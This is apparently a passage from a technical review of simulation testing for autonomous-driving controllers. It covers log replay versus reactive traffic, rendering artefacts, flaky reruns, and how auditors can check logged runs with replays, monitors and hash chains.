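Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of log replay with reactive traffic. They rebuilt street scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving logs, and tested four learned controllers that drive from camera images, one of which also uses lidar (a laser range scanner). Each controller drove 55 scenes from three slightly different starts, for up to 12 seconds per drive. It made every drive twice, once with log replay and once with reactive traffic. Four replay runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs.

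In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle follows its original path and schedule until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and catches up with its schedule once the way is clear. The simulator also adds vehicles where traffic is light.

With log replay, 39 to 47% of drives ended in a collision, depending on the controller. Li and colleagues hold the tested car responsible for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

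| Controller | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Under replay, 98% of the collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions. This is to be expected, because the fault rule excuses the tested car in hardly any other kind of collision. Only 6% of these collisions came within two seconds of the tested car braking harder than 4 m/s². In most cases, the tested car had simply driven more slowly than the person in the recording, as in the worked example.

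The fall from 195 drives with rear-end collisions to 9 is also partly due to design, since the reactive cars are programmed to brake for whatever is ahead, at 9 m/s² if the gap shrinks below 0.3 m. Li and colleagues did not test whether their traffic matches real driving. Still, the 656 drives total at most 2.2 hours, and real drivers would not hit the back of a car 195 times in that period, so nearly all of these collisions must be artefacts of the replay.

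The paper's abstract also claims that log replay under-counts the collisions that the tested car causes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, or by about four percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to +10). According to the results section, this change is not significant. The count rose for all four controllers, but they drove the same scenes, so the four increases are not independent evidence.

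Replay may under-count the controller's own mistakes, because a rear-end crash can end a drive before the controller makes one. But the reactive version also has extra vehicles, which give the controller more to hit. A larger experiment without the added vehicles could separate the two explanations.

The controllers ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although adjacent controllers scored too closely to separate. The order held partly because the scoring rule does not directly penalise collisions that the tested car did not cause. Counting every collision could have led to the opposite conclusion about VAD. Its combined total for the two kinds of collision was the lowest of the four under replay (70) and the highest with reactive traffic (46), although these totals count some drives twice.

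Results depend on both whether the traffic reacts and how it reacts. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with just three IDM cars, about half of the drives switched between collision and no collision, and UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed both the amount of traffic and its behaviour, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### When the images leave the recorded path

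A controller that drives from camera images needs new images as soon as it leaves the recorded path. Many simulators now produce them by Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then render the street from a new position, but the recording contains little information about how the scene looks from there, so blurred patches, holes and floating fragments appear. These defects, rather than a flaw in the controller, may cause the car to crash in the simulation.

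Li and colleagues repair the images with a second network, and this alone changes results. VAD completed 42% of its route with the repairs and 10% without them. They also mark each simulation step as trusted or not, using the controller's own ability to detect objects. For a sideways distance δ from the recorded path, they calculate

ρ(δ) = detection score at distance δ / detection score on the recorded path

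The trusted distance is the largest δ up to which this ratio stays at 0.9 or above. It is 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD, which keeps 96% of its detection score at 2 m but only 88% at 3 m. A step counts as trusted if the car is within this distance and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one.

By this test, 78% of all steps were trusted, and most of the others failed because of heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step, with a range from 51% for VAD to 79% for TransFuser. The images may have contributed to the other 36% of at-fault collisions.

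A trusted step can still have poor images, because the ratio compares one rendered view with another. Even on the recorded path, UniAD's detection score was 0.265 with rendered images and 0.380 with real ones. TransFuser and GaussianFusion had no trusted distance of their own, so UniAD's was used for them. The flag also describes only the moment of the crash, but a bad image a second earlier may have put the car on a collision course.

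Other cars cause a similar problem when they move in new ways. The recording car may have seen only the back of a vehicle, so if that vehicle now turns across the road, the simulator has to show a side that no camera recorded. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. In nine recorded scenes, they made one car cut in, approach head-on, or stand still facing the tested car, and removed all other moving traffic. Two settings for each behavior gave 54 runs. They then changed only how that car looked. Its position, movement and the box used to detect collisions stayed the same, as did the learned controller that drove the tested car.

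When the simulator drew the car from the recorded views alone, 12 of the 54 runs were free of collisions. That rose to 34 when it drew a complete car that a network had generated from a single recorded image, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). Complete cars from two other generators gave 30 and 33 collision-free runs against the same background, so the improvement doesn't depend on one method. The 22 extra collision-free runs came from better drawing rather than better driving. Nobody drove these scenarios on a real road, so the results don't show that 34 is the right number.

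The trusted-step flag might not catch such failures, because it measures only how far the tested car has strayed from its recorded path. The car could be exactly on that path while another vehicle turns a side towards it that the log never recorded. Testers who let other vehicles move in new ways would also need to check which angles the log shows each of them from.

### The case for log replay

Yadav and Meisen train their controller with reactive traffic but test it with log replay, despite knowing its drawbacks. They argue that with reactive traffic, the test results would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as on the controller's performance. With log replay, every controller faces exactly the same traffic movements, and another laboratory can repeat the test from the log alone.

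This argument is strongest when the controllers stay close to the recording and depart from it by similar amounts. That was roughly true in their main comparison, where drives lasted six seconds and the two versions of the controller stayed equally close to the recorded path. When the controller replanned every second, the version with closed-loop training collided in 2.00% of drives and the version without it in 2.74%. The collision rates of 39 to 47% in the study by Li and colleagues also come from log replay of nuScenes scenes, but those drives lasted up to twice as long and the controllers worked from rendered images.

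Log replay can penalise caution, even though every controller faces identical traffic. A controller that drives more slowly than the recorded driver will get hit from behind more often than one that keeps pace. Testers can reduce this bias by reporting rear-end collisions separately and recording how far each run had departed from the log when it failed. They can also rerun the failures with reactive traffic. If a collision disappears when the car behind can brake, an engineer should look at the trace before blaming the controller.

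Reactive traffic also makes a suite harder to keep fixed. Maintainers need to freeze only the log and the simulator for log replay, but for reactive traffic they must also freeze the traffic model, its settings and any random seeds. Retraining that model changes every scenario in which it drives, even if the scenario files stay the same. The recorded human path in nuPlan's difficult scenarios gained 17 points in this way, although the path itself did not change.

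## Why the same test can give different results

If a new controller gets a different result on a fixed test suite, engineers can attribute the change to the controller only if the old one would get the same result as before when rerun. A rerun can still give a different result when the scenario files, traffic model and random seeds are all frozen.

### Randomness by design and by accident

Some differences between runs are intentional. A simulator may drop a few lidar points to imitate weak reflections, or choose simulated drivers' next moves at random. Controllers can contain randomness too. GR00T N1.7, a network that controls robot arms from images and written instructions, turns random numbers into movements, so the same image and instruction can lead to different actions.

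Programs normally get random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Recording the seed makes intended randomness repeatable, as long as the seed controls every random choice. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is not the case in the CARLA simulator, where pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. If one pedestrian is standing where another should appear, CARLA leaves the second one out, and it keeps no record of how many it placed.

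Unintended differences come from the way a computer runs the simulator. Physics, images and traffic usually run in separate threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The operating system sets the order in which the threads run, so a camera image may show a car before it moves in one run and after it moves in another. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a calculation among many small units, which may finish in a different order each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a simulated rover whose network takes longer to process an image when the computer is busy. The rover then acts later and receives different images from then on.

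The time step can also vary. CARLA runs on a game engine, and many games set each time step to the duration of the previous frame so that game time matches real time. This could change a verdict in the braking suite. The scenario at 25 m/s from 80 m with friction 0.4 is impossible to pass with the suite's time step of 0.05 seconds, but it becomes possible on a computer that runs at 40 frames per second, which gives a time step of 0.025 seconds.

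### Why rounding alone does not cause it

Rounding alone does not make a repeated test give different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so nearly every calculation in a simulator is slightly wrong, but the same program on the same hardware, doing its calculations in the same order, makes exactly the same errors every time. Engineers often blame rounding for the differences, an explanation that Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) call a misconception in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*.

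Because computers round the result of each addition, a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If threads or a GPU add up forces in a different order, a car's position can change in its sixteenth digit. The closed loop can then enlarge the difference. For example, the controller might brake one step later, leaving another car without room to merge, and the two runs would then take different courses.

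Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs of the same situation differed in CARLA. They ran each of six situations 1,000 times, with cars and pedestrians following fixed paths at a junction and no learned controller. They fixed the time step at 0.05 seconds and made the simulator wait for outside programs at every step. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs.

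The largest value was 59 cm, when a car hit a pedestrian. The position of a second car, not involved in the collision, began to vary about five seconds later. When only pedestrians were present, positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. The study used a version of CARLA that is now old, so the 59 cm figure is mainly of historical interest, but the results also show how rare a deviation can be. In an initial test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 cm. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 97% chance of showing no such deviation.

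### How often reruns disagree

Osikowicz and colleagues ran all 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times each in a later version of CARLA, with a learned controller called TransFuser++. The outcome changed between runs in 96 of the routes (43.6%). They also ran 1,000 randomly generated scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and the outcome changed in three of them.

In the 43.6% figure, an outcome counts as changed if the number of violations of any requirement changes. A scenario in which the tested car goes through one red light in some runs and two in others is therefore flaky, although the car fails every time. The share of scenarios in which a strict pass or fail changed may be lower. In one of the flakiest scenarios, another car cuts in on a three-lane motorway. In one run it pulls ahead of the tested car before cutting in, and the crash forces the tested car to stop. In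 another it is still behind when it cuts in, the impact is milder, and the tested car finishes the route. Both runs would fail if any collision counted as a failure.

Results for most requirements varied little. The two that varied most were the requirements not to drive much more slowly than the surrounding traffic and not to collide with other vehicles. Both depend on how the simulator moves the other cars. A known fault in this CARLA version's collision detection may also have contributed.

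The results do not show that MetaDrive is the better simulator, because the controllers and scenarios also differed. TransFuser++ processes camera images and lidar, while the MetaDrive controller was a small network that received only simulated lidar readings. The CARLA scenarios were built around dangerous events, and the MetaDrive ones were ordinary drives on random roads.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), suggests how much these differences matter. It counted only changes between pass and fail, again over ten runs, with seeds fixed wherever the simulators allowed it. In the simulator BeamNG, using its built-in driver, the lane-keeping verdict changed in about 1% of tests on an empty one-lane road and about two thirds of tests in a small town with traffic. The rate also varied with the controller.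 In CARLA, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 1.2% of tests with Pylot, which combines several networks with a conventional controller, and in 40% with Transfuser, a single network that drives directly from sensor data. The Transfuser figure comes from only 100 tests, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Finding where two runs part

Osikowicz and colleagues locate the source of a difference by comparing two traces of the same scenario and finding the first element that does not match. Each trace alternates between observations, at odd positions, and actions, at even positions.

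- **Position 1:** the simulator produced a different opening observation.
- **Position 2:** the controller received the same observation in both runs but returned a different action.
- **Position 3:** the first observation and the first action matched, but the simulator then produced a different second observation.

An odd position therefore points to the simulator and an even one to the controller. One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the version given here follows from the paper's own definition of a trace.

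In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them at position 1, 3 or 5. These positions are the first three observations and cover the first tenth of a second. The other three scenarios diverged at positions 18, 19 and 23. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them in the first two observations and nine in the first two actions. The researchers conclude that most of the variation begins while the simulator sets up the scenario.

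The method finds when a difference first appears in the traces, which may be later than when it arises. If a car beyond the sensors' range starts in a slightly different place, the traces match until the car comes within range.

A bigger weakness is that the study compares elements using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. A throttle of 0.2 in one run and 0.4 in the other, with no braking or steering, counts as a perfect match. The method would then detect the first difference in the next observation, at position 3, and wrongly attribute it to the simulator. Amini and colleagues detected no variation in the outputs of the networks themselves in Pylot and Transfuser, which makes the simulator the more likely source in CARLA. An exact comparison of the logged numbers would be a stronger test.

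The same study multiplies the similarities of all elements up to a given time. This product falls below 10% after 12 seconds in CARLA, but is still 95.4% after two minutes in MetaDrive. The CARLA product can be this low even when the individual observations and actions are very similar, because 12 seconds of driving contain 480 elements, and 480 factors of 0.995 multiply to about 9%.

### What a flaky scenario does to a comparison

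Suppose a controller fails a scenario in 20% of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that it passes ten runs in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. A tester needs 14 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because the probability that the controller passes all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

If testers run two identical controllers once each, the verdicts differ when the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse. The probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Half of these cases look like a fault in the newer controller and half look like an improvement. Rarer failures cause fewer false alarms but take far more runs to find:

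| Failure rate per run | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that two identical controllers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 50% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 | 32% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 59 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 299 | 2.0% |

The total score is steadier than the individual verdicts. In a suite of 220 scenarios where 96 each fail 20% of the time and the rest never change, two identical controllers would get different verdicts on about 31 scenarios. Those differences would mostly cancel, so the total scores would typically differ by only four or five passes. A gain of 20 passes would therefore be good evidence of improvement, but a changed verdict on just one of the 96 would be weak evidence of a difference between the controllers until someone reran both on that scenario.

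Flakiness also affects the search for new failures. Amini and colleagues generated random tests for Pylot and looked for ones in which the car came too close to another vehicle. They found 19 when they ran each test once and 66 when they ran each ten times. The second search used ten times as many simulations, so it was not necessarily more efficient, but it shows that single runs had missed many failures.

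### Making runs repeatable, and what it costs

The easiest remedies are a fixed time step and a seed for every random generator. A fixed step makes the simulator wait for slow calculations, so a minute of simulated driving can take several minutes. Neither remedy is enough, since Chance et al. and Amini et al. each used a fixed step or made the simulator wait for the controller, and still saw large differences.

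Starting a run from a saved state skips the set-up phase, where most of the CARLA traces diverged. The saved state has to contain everything that affects the next step, including speeds, the state of the random generators and any memory inside the controller. It may not load in another version of the simulator, and starting from it does not prevent differences that arise later in the run.

Testers can also use the same software versions and the same kind of machine for every run. Chance and colleagues found that the load on the machine also affected the results. When they kept it at or below 75% and discarded everything after a collision, every position stayed within their tolerance of 1 cm. This leaves at least a quarter of the machine's capacity unused and loses whatever happens after an impact, such as whether the car recovers. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced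 the variation but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to one processor core gave only a 2% improvement.

Pinning a simulator version also preserves its old faults. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend using the latest release of a simulator, and CARLA's developers say the simulator has become more repeatable. But a new release changes the suite, so testers have to rerun the old controllers.

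Where variation remains, testers need repeated runs and a pass rule set in advance. A controller that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of passing if all ten runs must succeed, 68% if at least eight must, and 97% if at least six must. Testers commonly rerun a failed test once and keep the better result, which gives this controller a 96% chance of passing. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true failure rate.

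Repeating tests takes a lot of machine time. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking at least 30 scenarios before the main experiment by running each one ten times, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. At that speed, ten runs of all 220 Bench2Drive routes would take one machine more than a week. Runs can also take much longer. The CARLA scenarios that Foster and colleagues collected took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving.

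Testers can skip some of these runs. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses sequential statistical tests, which check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Amini and colleagues trained programs to predict from a single run whether a test's scores would vary noticeably. For Pylot, 92% of the tests the program flagged did vary, and it flagged 76% of all the tests that varied. However, the training data came from running 1,000 tests ten times each, and the researchers expect each program to work only for the combination of simulator and controller it was trained on.

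### Debugging a failure that comes and goes

To repair a fault, an engineer needs to reproduce it. One established method, delta debugging, removes parts of a failing test as long as the failure persists, until little remains except what causes it. Suppose a rover leaves its track at the 17th waypoint of a route. The engineer starts the rover at the ninth waypoint and, if it still leaves the track, at the 13th. If the failure disappears, the engineer puts some of the route back.

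When a test is flaky, a single run can't show whether the missing part of the route mattered or the rover passed by chance. Valle and colleagues run each shortened test 30 times and sort the failures by kind. They accept the shorter test if the original kind of failure is not much rarer and a statistical test finds no difference in details such as where the rover left the track. A faster version makes provisional cuts based on single runs, checks them later with the 30 runs, and goes back a step if the check fails.

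The researchers tried the method on three systems with different sources of randomness: a program that uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers, a simulated rover with unpredictable timing, and robot arms controlled by GR00T N1.7. In all three, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The researchers suggest that a long run has more points at which random events can change its course, so shortening it removes variation unrelated to the fault.

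That makes the shortened test useful for repairs, but its failure rate is not that of the original scenario. The shortened test starts the rover in a state that may already be close to failure, and it doesn't measure how often the rover reaches that state from the original start. Both tests are worth keeping, the short one for finding the fault and the long one for checking whether the repair made a difference.

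The number of runs per check affects both the result and how long shortening a test takes. On one of the rover's three tracks, tests shortened with ten runs per check reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average, while tests shortened with 30 runs did so every time. Shortening a test took about two hours on each track with ten runs per check and between 7 and 15 hours with 40. The researchers also tried 50 but gave up because shortening a single test could take more than a day. If the original failure is rare, even 30 runs may produce few failures to compare, and a statistical test that finds no difference between two small sets of failures is weak evidence that they are the same.

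### When exact repeatability hides real variation

Traffic and sensor readings vary on real roads, so a tester who removes all variation may miss failures that would happen in use. Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten reruns for each of 40 flaky CARLA tests. Only one test showed something physically impossible: the streets disappeared beneath the car. In 28 tests, every run looked like normal driving, but small differences between runs sometimes determined whether the car hit something. The other 11 showed erratic behaviour, such as a car suddenly spinning round. The researchers argue for keeping all 39, but they attribute the erratic behaviour to the simulator's own autopilot and traffic, so those 11 are of little use for judging a learned controller. The 28 are better evidence that discarding flaky tests would hide real weaknesses.

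A fixed seed can hide a controller's weakness completely. Suppose a pedestrian's walking speed varies at random, and a controller hits the pedestrian at 20% of the possible speeds. If the testers freeze one seed, there is an 80% chance that it gives a speed at which the controller passes. Every rerun will then pass and the scenario will look stable, although the controller would still hit the pedestrian at 20% of the possible speeds. Randomness inside a controller causes the same problem. GR00T N1.7 draws new random numbers each time it acts, so a test with one frozen seed covers only one sequence of draws, which the robot may never repeat in use.

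Unintended variation, however, is a poor substitute for realistic variation. Thread timing depends on how busy a computer is, not on how pedestrians walk or how wet the road is. If a scenario fails in two of ten reruns because of thread timing, the failures show that the controller is close to the boundary between passing and failing, but not that the car would fail 20% of the time on a real road. Testers can show how close the controller is by reporting the smallest and largest margins over the reruns. A controller that always stops 3 m short of an obstacle is safer than one that stops anywhere from 0.1 m to 3 m short, even if both pass every time.

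Foster and colleagues instead accept uncontrolled runs and separate causes statistically. The tester draws a diagram of which variables can affect which others, then uses it to estimate, for example, whether the model of car affects the number of violations after accounting for differences in traffic. This method can use existing logs, but the logs must cover the conditions of interest, and a mistake in the diagram can produce a wrong answer.

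For a fixed suite, it is simpler to list several seeds as separate scenarios. Each scenario is then as repeatable as the simulator allows, and the set still covers a range of walking speeds. With 14 randomly chosen seeds, there is a 95% chance that a controller that hits the pedestrian 20% of the time will do so at least once. Engineers can replay a seed that produces a collision while they look for the fault, then test the repaired controller on all 14 seeds and some new ones.

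## What a log of states and actions lets an auditor check

If a rerun would take too long or the vendor has withdrawn the controller, an auditor can still examine the log of the original runs. What the auditor can prove from it depends on what the testers recorded at each step.

### What each entry needs

| Logged item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Time and step number | To find missing steps and delays |
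| Observation as the controller received it | To run the controller again on the same input |
| Full simulator state | To replay or restart the run, and to apply the pass rule to true distances |
| Action requested and action executed | To tell a controller's mistake from a worn brake |
| The controller's internal memory | To reproduce an action that depends on earlier observations |
| Random seeds and generator states | To repeat the same random events |
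| Identifiers of controller, software and scenario | To know what the verdict is about |

The observation a controller receives can differ from what its sensors produced. In *EmbodiedIntentBench*, Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that search for people with a camera. On one flight, the drone's recognition network processed only nine of the camera's 18 images, because it was still busy with one image when the next arrived. When the researchers let the networks process every image, the number of successful missions rose from 218 to 255 out of 648, and two of the strategies swapped places in the ranking. If a log contains all the camera's images but doesn't record which ones the drone processed, an auditor could wrongly assume that the controller had information from all of them.

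Research datasets often contain little more than observations and actions. RLDS, a format from Google, stores an observation, an action and a reward (a score) for each time step, and marks whether a run reached its natural end or was cut off. Minari, a library for sharing such datasets, has similar fields, as well as fields for the name of the program that made the data, a link to its code and each run's seed. Testers can add fields to either format, but neither requires the full simulator state or the controller's memory.

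In the braking suite, an auditor needs only the gaps, speeds and brake commands, and can calculate the friction from them. In the run from 60 m at 20 m/s, a brake command of 0.412 lowers the speed from 20.00 to 19.86 m/s in 0.05 seconds, which gives a friction of about 0.69, within rounding error of 0.7. If the log listed this run under the scenario with friction 0.4, the auditor would have found an error. A car that drives from camera images is much harder to audit this way. The positions of all road users don't show whether a van hid the pedestrian from the camera, and a single image doesn't determine the action of a network that remembers earlier images.

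Missing log entries limit what can be checked later. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested rules for choosing among four candidate actions that a robot-arm network proposes at each decision. For one batch of rules, they no longer have the records of individual decisions, so they cannot tell how often the candidates' scores tied, or confirm in every case whether the program preferred high scores or low ones. Where they do have records, two of the rules gave all four candidates the same score at 60% and 79% of decisions, respectively, and the program then took the first candidate by default. An auditor could not have found these ties from the success rates alone.

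### Feeding logged observations back to the controller

To test whether a particular controller produced a run, the auditor loads the version recorded in the log, clears its memory, feeds it the logged observations in order and compares its outputs with the logged actions. In the braking run, the second entry has a gap of 59.00 m, a speed of 19.86 m/s and a brake command of 0.414. The stand-in controller's formula gives 19.86² / (17.66 × 54), which is also 0.414. If the vendor had instead tested a more cautious controller that always brakes fully, the logged command would be 1, which would clearly not match.

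The auditor needs the observation rather than the true state. Suppose the true gap is 39 m, the radar reads 40 m and the car is travelling at 15 m/s. The controller commands 0.364. An auditor who has only the true gap would calculate 0.375 and might wrongly conclude that a different controller had issued the command.

A controller with memory has to receive the whole sequence of states from the start, unless the log includes its memory at a later step. A controller that uses random numbers, such as GR00T N1.7, also needs the same random numbers as in the logged run. Even then, a different graphics processor may change the last digits of an output, so the auditor has to set a tolerance beforehand. If the tolerance is too wide, the auditor could miss that the network was slightly retrained.

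If the logged actions match the recomputed ones at every step, the named controller, or one that behaves identically on these inputs, could have produced them. The observations may still not come from a real run, because anyone who has the controller can invent a list of gaps and speeds and compute the matching brake commands.

### Replaying logged actions in the simulator

An auditor can also test the simulator, without running the controller, by giving it the logged actions and comparing the resulting states with the logged ones. The auditor can replay the whole run from the first state, or load each logged state, apply one action and compare the next state. Going step by step takes more storage because every entry must hold the full state, but it shows exactly where a disagreement begins and keeps small errors from accumulating.

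In the braking suite's narrowest failure, at 15 m/s from 60 m with friction 0.4, the car overshoots by about a third of a metre. Someone could make this run look like a pass by changing the last few gaps from negative to positive, but the gap would then shrink by less than 0.05 v in at least one step, and an auditor would find the edit by replaying the log. To hide it, the forger would also have to alter the speeds or the starting gap, and the brake commands would then no longer match the controller's formula. A log that passes both the controller check and the simulator check describes a run that this controller could have made in this simulator.

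Coarse records weaken the replay test. If the log rounds the brake command to three decimals, the recorded command can be off by 0.0005, and at friction 0.7 a constant error of that size shifts the car by about 6 cm over six seconds. The log must also contain the requested action if the simulator models the brakes, or the executed action if it doesn't. If the simulator varies between runs, even accurate logs will fail, so the auditor has to find where the logged and replayed traces first diverge before suspecting anyone of falsifying the log.

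Yuan and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on their own archive. They returned to a saved moment in a task where a simulated robot arm turns off a stove, and repeated one continuation of the run four times. The states, actions and final outcome agreed in all four repeats, and the actions and outcome also matched the archived run. The audit still failed under its own rules because the runs had different digests of the controller's internal data and the random generator's state. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data change.

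When the researchers read the code, they found that the controller's digest included memory addresses, which can change each time the program starts even if the stored values are the same. They also found that the program computed the random generator's digest from a shortened version of the generator's state, so a change in the part left out would not affect the digest. The archive doesn't contain the values behind the digests, so the researchers could not determine whether these two faults explain every difference.

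The matching states and actions are good evidence that this continuation is repeatable, and a bookkeeping error is the most likely reason for the mismatch. But the audit covered only one of 768 continuations, and Yuan and colleagues rightly do not extend the result to the others. Testers can avoid this kind of mismatch by computing digests only from values that affect the run, written in a fixed order and at full precision. They can also keep the values themselves, since two different digests show that something changed but do not identify what.

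### Applying a new pass rule to old traces

Pass rules change more often than controllers do, and a safety team can apply a new rule to the 36 existing traces without running anything. If the team requires the controller to stop more than 2 m from the obstacle, instead of just short of it, the stand-in controller's passes drop from 27 to 26. The run that now fails is the one at 15 m/s from 80 m on the slippery road, where the controller stops only about 0.8 m short. The next closest pass, at 25 m/s from 60 m with friction 0.7, leaves a gap of about 2.3 m.

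Rescoring a log under a new pass rule gives an exact result if the controller doesn't know the rule, because its actions would have been the same. But some controllers receive the rule as an input. Bhattacharjya and colleagues gave their drones' software a mission contract that specified how many people to find, how many sightings should confirm each one and when to report. They then rescored the recorded missions under 144 versions of the contract. In a separate experiment, they reran the software with some changed contracts. Its actions changed in 54 of 1,944 cases, and only one mission had a different outcome from the one rescoring predicted. Rescoring worked well here because most of the strategies rarely acted on the contract. It would be less reliable for a controller that plans around its requirements.

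Rescoring cannot supply data missing from the log. A rule about passenger comfort needs accelerations, and a rule that allows light contact needs a record of what happened afterward, which the log lacks if the simulator stopped at the first collision. Rescoring also lets a team try many rules on the same traces and pick one that favors its controller. Bhattacharjya and colleagues chose their 144 versions before scoring them, although they had already seen results for five contracts.

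### Monitoring a formal requirement

A monitor can also check a trace against a requirement in temporal logic. The requirement that the gap always exceeds 2 m has the form

G (gap > 2)

where G means "at every step". To calculate the margin, the monitor subtracts 2 from each logged gap and takes the smallest result. For gaps of 40, 22, 9, 3.5 and 3.1 m, the differences are 38, 20, 7, 1.5 and 1.1, so the margin is 1.1 m. The same few rules cover longer formulas:

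| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| x > c at one step | x − c |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| A at every step | the smallest margin over the steps |
| A at some step | the largest margin over the steps |

The combined margin can mislead when a formula mixes different units. The braking suite requires the gap to stay above zero and the car to stop within 30 seconds. If a monitor treats any speed below 0.1 m/s as stopped, the margin for stopping can never exceed 0.1. The combined margin is the smaller of the two, so runs that stop 5 m and 0.8 m from the obstacle both score 0.1. Testers can rescale the quantities or, more simply, report a margin for each requirement.

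A monitor has no data on what happened between two entries. Suppose the last two gaps in the example, 3.5 and 3.1 m, are to a moving car and were logged one second apart, and the gap can change by at most 5 m/s. The gap could have fallen to (3.5 + 3.1 − 5 × 1) / 2 = 0.8 m and then widened again, breaking the requirement without the monitor detecting it. If the entries were 0.1 seconds apart, the lowest possible gap would be 3.05 m. Sensor error also reduces the margin. If each distance may be off by half a metre, a margin of 1.1 m guarantees only 0.6 m.

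Some verdicts also depend on how the recording ended. A single gap below 2 m breaks the requirement, but if a trace stops early, an auditor cannot tell whether the rest of the run would have met it. The auditor also cannot tell whether the run would have reached its goal, so Yuan and colleagues treat a run that stops before success or the time limit as unknown rather than failed.

### Restarting from a logged moment with another action

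A log that holds full states lets an engineer test whether a different action would have prevented a failure. In the braking run at 20 m/s from 60 m on the slippery road, the car hits the obstacle after about four seconds. The engineer can restart the simulator from successive log entries and brake fully from each one. The car stops about half a metre short of the obstacle when full braking starts from the state logged at 0.75 seconds, but hits it when braking starts from the state at 0.85 seconds. Full braking could therefore have prevented the collision only until about three seconds before impact, long before the controller's brake command reached 1.

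Random events make restarts harder to interpret. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator in which eight firefighting units, some on the ground and some in the air, try to contain a spreading fire. The program saves the fire, the units' positions, water supplies and timers, the history of observations and actions, the code's internal records and the state of the random number generator, so that any moment can be replayed.

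The random number generator's state matters because random variation can be much larger than the effect of an action. Moghaddasi measured how much burning one unit prevented in a single step by replaying that step with and without the unit's work. When both replays had the same random fire spread, no unit appeared to make the fire worse. When each replay had its own random spread, the variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger, and firefighting appeared to increase the burning in 46.9% of cases.

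Shared randomness helps less over a longer period, because different actions lead to different situations, where later random events have different effects. Moghaddasi also replayed each of a unit's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire. For one trained system, even 256 replays per action left too much noise to rank the actions.

Often no single action decides the outcome. Yuan and colleagues restarted their robot arm from 48 saved moments, tried 16 candidate actions at each, and then let the same controller take over. At 42 of the moments, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. So if an engineer changes one action and the run still fails, that doesn't show the original action was right. The cause may lie earlier, or in how the controller behaves from that point on. All the candidates came from the robot's own network, so an action it never proposes might have prevented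 some of the failures.

The engineer can also use restarts to test other causes, for example by changing the friction and keeping the controller the same. Without a simulator, using the log to estimate how a different controller would have scored requires statistical methods and stronger assumptions.

### Missing steps, altered entries and missing runs

An auditor can use step numbers and times to find simple gaps in a log. If a simulator advances by 0.05 seconds and two neighbouring entries are 0.15 seconds apart, two entries are missing between them. If the log closes with an entry giving the total number of steps, the auditor can also check whether someone has cut off the end, where most collisions are.

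A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The logging program computes a digest hₖ for entry eₖ from the entry itself and the previous digest:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

The digests come from a standard hash function, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same digest. Each digest also covers the one before it, so changing entry 40 changes its digest and every later one. But someone who controls the whole file can recompute the chain, so the tester has to give the last digest to someone else as soon as the run ends, or sign it with a secret key stored in hardware that the people being audited cannot reach. A signature proves that the key holder vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries were true when the program wrote them.

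An auditor cannot tell from the log of one run whether the tester left out other runs. A controller that fails a scenario 20% of the time has a 99.2% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the tester publishes only a passing run, its log will still be complete, correctly signed and fully reproducible. The remedy is for the tester to deposit the scenario list, the digest of the controller and the number of attempts with an outsider before testing, number every run when it starts, and account for every number afterwards, including crashed and aborted runs.

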